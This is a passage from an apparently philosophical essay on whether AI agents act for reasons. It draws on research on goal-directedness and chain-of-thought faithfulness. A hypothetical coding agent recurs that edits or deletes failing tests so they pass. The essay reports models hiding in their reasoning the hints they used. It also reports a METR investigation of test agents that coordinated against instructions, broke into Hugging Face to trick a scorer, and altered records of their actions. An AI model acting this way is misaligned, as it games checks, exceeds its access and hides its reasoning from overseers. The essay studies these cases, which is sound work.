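Butterfill uses an example to show that some actions do depend on awareness of reasons. Tom overtakes recklessly to impress his passenger, although he knows that bad driving won't impress her. His action is irrational by his own standards, and we can't explain that irrationality if his reasons are just whatever normally makes such actions succeed. The coding agent might write that editing the test would defeat the purpose of the task and then edit the test. It might be irrational in the same way as Tom, or it might have a purpose other than the one the programmer gave it.

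### Treating an agent as if it had a mind

Dennett thought we could predict what a system will do by considering its physical make-up, its design, or what it would be rational for it to do given the beliefs and desires it ought to have. He called the last approach the intentional stance. Someone playing chess against a computer can usually predict its moves best by assuming that it wants to win and will see an obvious threat.

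*The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, an online essay, argues that the physical and design stances are not enough for language models. Facts about graphics cards and network layers hardly help someone trying to get useful answers from a model. Another essay, *Tools, Agents, and Sycophantic Things*, applies the intentional stance to a single conversation without concluding that the model is a person, and switches to the design stance when that is more useful. A programmer can therefore predict a coding agent's next edit by supposing that it wants the tests to pass, without deciding whether it really does.

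Interpretationists, as Lederman and Mahowald (2024) describe them in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, hold that a system has beliefs and desires if its behaviour is well explained by the hypothesis that it does. Lederman and Mahowald ask whether a language model merely passes on what people have written, as a photocopier does. They see a difficulty for this idea when a model invents a name for a new thing, since it can't have copied the connection between the two. If the model has intentions, it could have established the connection itself.

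Lederman and Mahowald point out that interpretationists can hold that a system could have such attitudes without being conscious or sentient. On this view, the coding agent could want the tests to pass without feeling anything. But a desire for the programmer's approval would explain the edit equally well. An interpretationist has to look at more of the agent's behaviour or accept that there may be no fact about which of the two it wants.

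In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein also look inside the system, asking whether language models have internal representations of the world and stable dispositions to act. They find the evidence on dispositions inconclusive, and this is the evidence that a Humean who follows Smith needs most.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) are more sceptical. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, they argue that a model's outputs could have literal meanings only if the model had certain intentions, which it can't plausibly have. If they are right, the agent's sentence "the test was wrong" has no literal meaning, so it doesn't state a reason. But the agent could still have goals, because the intentions they discuss are the ones that give words their meaning, and a shark can pursue a fish without those.

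### Measuring goal-directedness

Several groups of researchers have tried to measure how far a system pursues goals. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott et al., 2024) compares how well we can predict a system's behaviour by supposing that it pursues some goal with how well we can predict it by supposing that it acts at random. This approach is close to the intentional stance and has a similar weakness. If the coding agent edits failing tests by habit, we can predict this by supposing that its goal is to edit failing tests. But it would have that goal only in the thin sense in which the widower's goal was to roll around in his wife's clothes.

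Roughly, under the definition in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward et al., 2024), an agent acts with the intention of bringing something about if it would have been willing to act differently had that thing been guaranteed anyway. The last row of the table above relies on this idea, since deleting the failing test guarantees that the remaining ones pass. By the same definition, cheering Ruth up wasn't the traveller's purpose in visiting her. The definition is harder to apply to someone like Al, who had two reasons to mow. If either reason would have been enough, he would still mow for the other if one outcome were guaranteed.

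A system may also fail to reach a goal because it lacks the ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore treats goal-directedness as how fully a model uses its abilities towards a goal. The researchers gave models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI four tasks that combine several abilities, and used simpler subtasks to estimate what each model could do. If the subtasks suggest that a model could succeed in 80 attempts out of 100, but it succeeds in only 60, the shortfall is a sign that it isn't fully using its abilities. Most of the models fell short in this way, though later models may do better.

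Such a shortfall doesn't show that a model has no goal. The tired man who stayed in his chair still wanted water, and a model may likewise have another goal, such as finishing quickly, that competes with the one in its instructions. A model can also score high while pursuing the wrong goal. The coding agent might use all its abilities to make the tests pass without trying to make the function work.

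*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests an agent's behaviour and examines the model's internal representations. The researchers first checked what the agent was capable of, then changed its environment in controlled ways and gave it tasks with more than one goal. The agent did equally well when a change left the task as hard as before, and it coped with goals that were only means to other goals. But harder tasks and irrelevant features that looked like goals affected its performance. These results fit an agent that has a goal but also responds to superficial cues.

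The same researchers used probes, simple programs trained to read information from a model's internal activity, to look for information relevant to the goal before and after the model had reasoned about what to do. Suppose a probe on the coding agent finds the proposition that all the tests pass. The agent might be representing this as already true or as something to bring about, and the finding doesn't show which of these two directions of fit applies. It also doesn't show that the agent uses the information.

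In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) sets the more demanding aim of explaining AI systems by their attitudes to propositions. This requires finding out which propositions a system represents and whether it believes them, wants them to be true or assigns them some probability. One central challenge, which he calls "thought logging", is to build systems that record all of an AI system's relevant attitudes over time. A log for the coding agent might include the belief that the function returned 11 and the desire for the tests to pass.

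Such a log would help a Humean a great deal, but it wouldn't settle the dispute between psychologism and Dancy's view. Both sides could accept an entry showing that the agent changed the test because it believed the documentation gave 11.

### Whether an agent's written reasoning gives its reasons

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they act, and Chalmers assesses this "chain of thought" as a possible source of information about their attitudes. The reasoning looks like the kind of deliberation Dancy describes, since most of it is about the task and not the model. If the coding agent writes "the documentation gives 11, so the test is out of date" and then edits the test, the text seems to give its reason for the edit.

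*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. On average, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. The researchers also trained models in settings where following a hint to a wrong answer earned a reward. The models learned to follow the hints on more than 99 per cent of the questions, but in five of the six settings they mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

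These models were from early 2025, and the results may have depended on the tasks. A model can often use a hint without writing anything down. Emmons and colleagues (2025) argued that written reasoning is more informative when a task is too hard to do without it, because the model then has to use the text to work out what to do.

Adding the hints changed the models' answers, but this doesn't show that the hints were the models' reasons. A model might treat the professor's opinion as evidence for an answer and omit this reason from its account. Or the hint might make the model more likely to give one answer without the model treating it as favouring anything, just as John's presence in London can help explain Mary's trip without being her reason for going. We could distinguish these cases by varying how credible the hint is. A model that treats the hint as evidence should follow an expert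 more often than it follows someone known to be wrong.

### Two purposes for one attack

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had to choose between rival explanations of why the agents did so. Its investigators read messages between the agents and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning.

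Each agent had to exploit a particular weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a "flag", a string of characters that proves success. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. They might have been looking in Hugging Face's private data for solutions to their tasks, or for information about the automatic scorer that they could use to trick it. METR concluded that the second motive was more important.

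Part of the evidence is the agents' own reasoning. METR used AI systems to analyse 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label every motive each one expressed.

| Motive expressed on joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
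| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These counts do little to separate the two explanations, because at least 86 of the 100 agents must have expressed both of the most common motives. When METR's AI analysts picked a primary motive for each agent, they chose understanding or getting access to the scorer for about 60 per cent and finding solutions or records for about 30 per cent. Even that division is uncertain, since an agent might want the records to learn how the scorer worked. METR didn't have time to check the classifications carefully, and warns that its AI analysts made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying.

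The agents' situation provides better evidence. Many of them had concluded that their tasks were impossible, so they had little use for solutions. They had also worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks, but they thought the scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for getting the flags that way. So they still needed a way past the scorer. Many were already working on one before the attack began, and the attack grew out of this work.

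A more direct test would have been to give some agents complete information about the scorer and others a solution, and see which of them lost interest in Hugging Face, but METR couldn't run experiments on the main model involved because OpenAI had withdrawn it. One of the agents coordinating the earlier work hoped to find a connection between Hugging Face and the software it was meant to attack. It seemed to lose interest when other agents found none, as we would expect if its purpose was to find one, but its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may just have stopped running.

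In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, the agents also altered the record of some of their actions, mostly as small experiments. In the cases METR saw, their reasoning about tampering was aimed at the scorer, not at people, and they didn't seem interested in disguising it. This makes it less likely that they wrote the reasoning to mislead an investigator, but the reasoning could still leave out things that influenced them, as in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

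The agents were wrong about the scorer, since OpenAI wasn't using one that read transcripts. METR thinks the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. If they acted for reasons at all, this was an error case on a large scale. Alvarez would say that they had only an apparent reason for trying to trick such a scorer, while a propositionalist would say that they had a genuine reason with false content. Both would agree that we can't make sense of the agents' effort without mentioning what they took to be true.

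Some of the agents' evaluations had surprisingly little effect on what they did. One agent wrote that attacking outside systems was "outside intended scope", noted that its task was impossible and that its peers were doing the same, and continued. METR found that ethical concerns rarely limited what the agents did. In one case, though, an agent asked the others whether it should email a researcher to request access to data, and gave up the idea when another agent objected that this would be manipulating a real person. A pure cognitivist could say that the evaluation motivated the agents in the email case but failed to in others, as with Stocker's politician. A Humean could say that the agents wanted to succeed more than to stay within bounds, and that sending the email mattered less to them.

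Agents also sometimes risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. METR describes this as altruism towards peers, and some of the agents noted in their reasoning that the results would help others but not themselves. But a researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases. Helping might therefore have been one of their goals or a trained response to requests from other agents. METR didn't investigate which.

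Even agents that seemed to have a purpose often had no clear idea how attacking Hugging Face would serve it. They hoped to find something interesting and share it. They resembled the people in Butterfill's example who run for a bus and want to catch it, but couldn't say whether they are trying to reach it in time or to make the driver wait.
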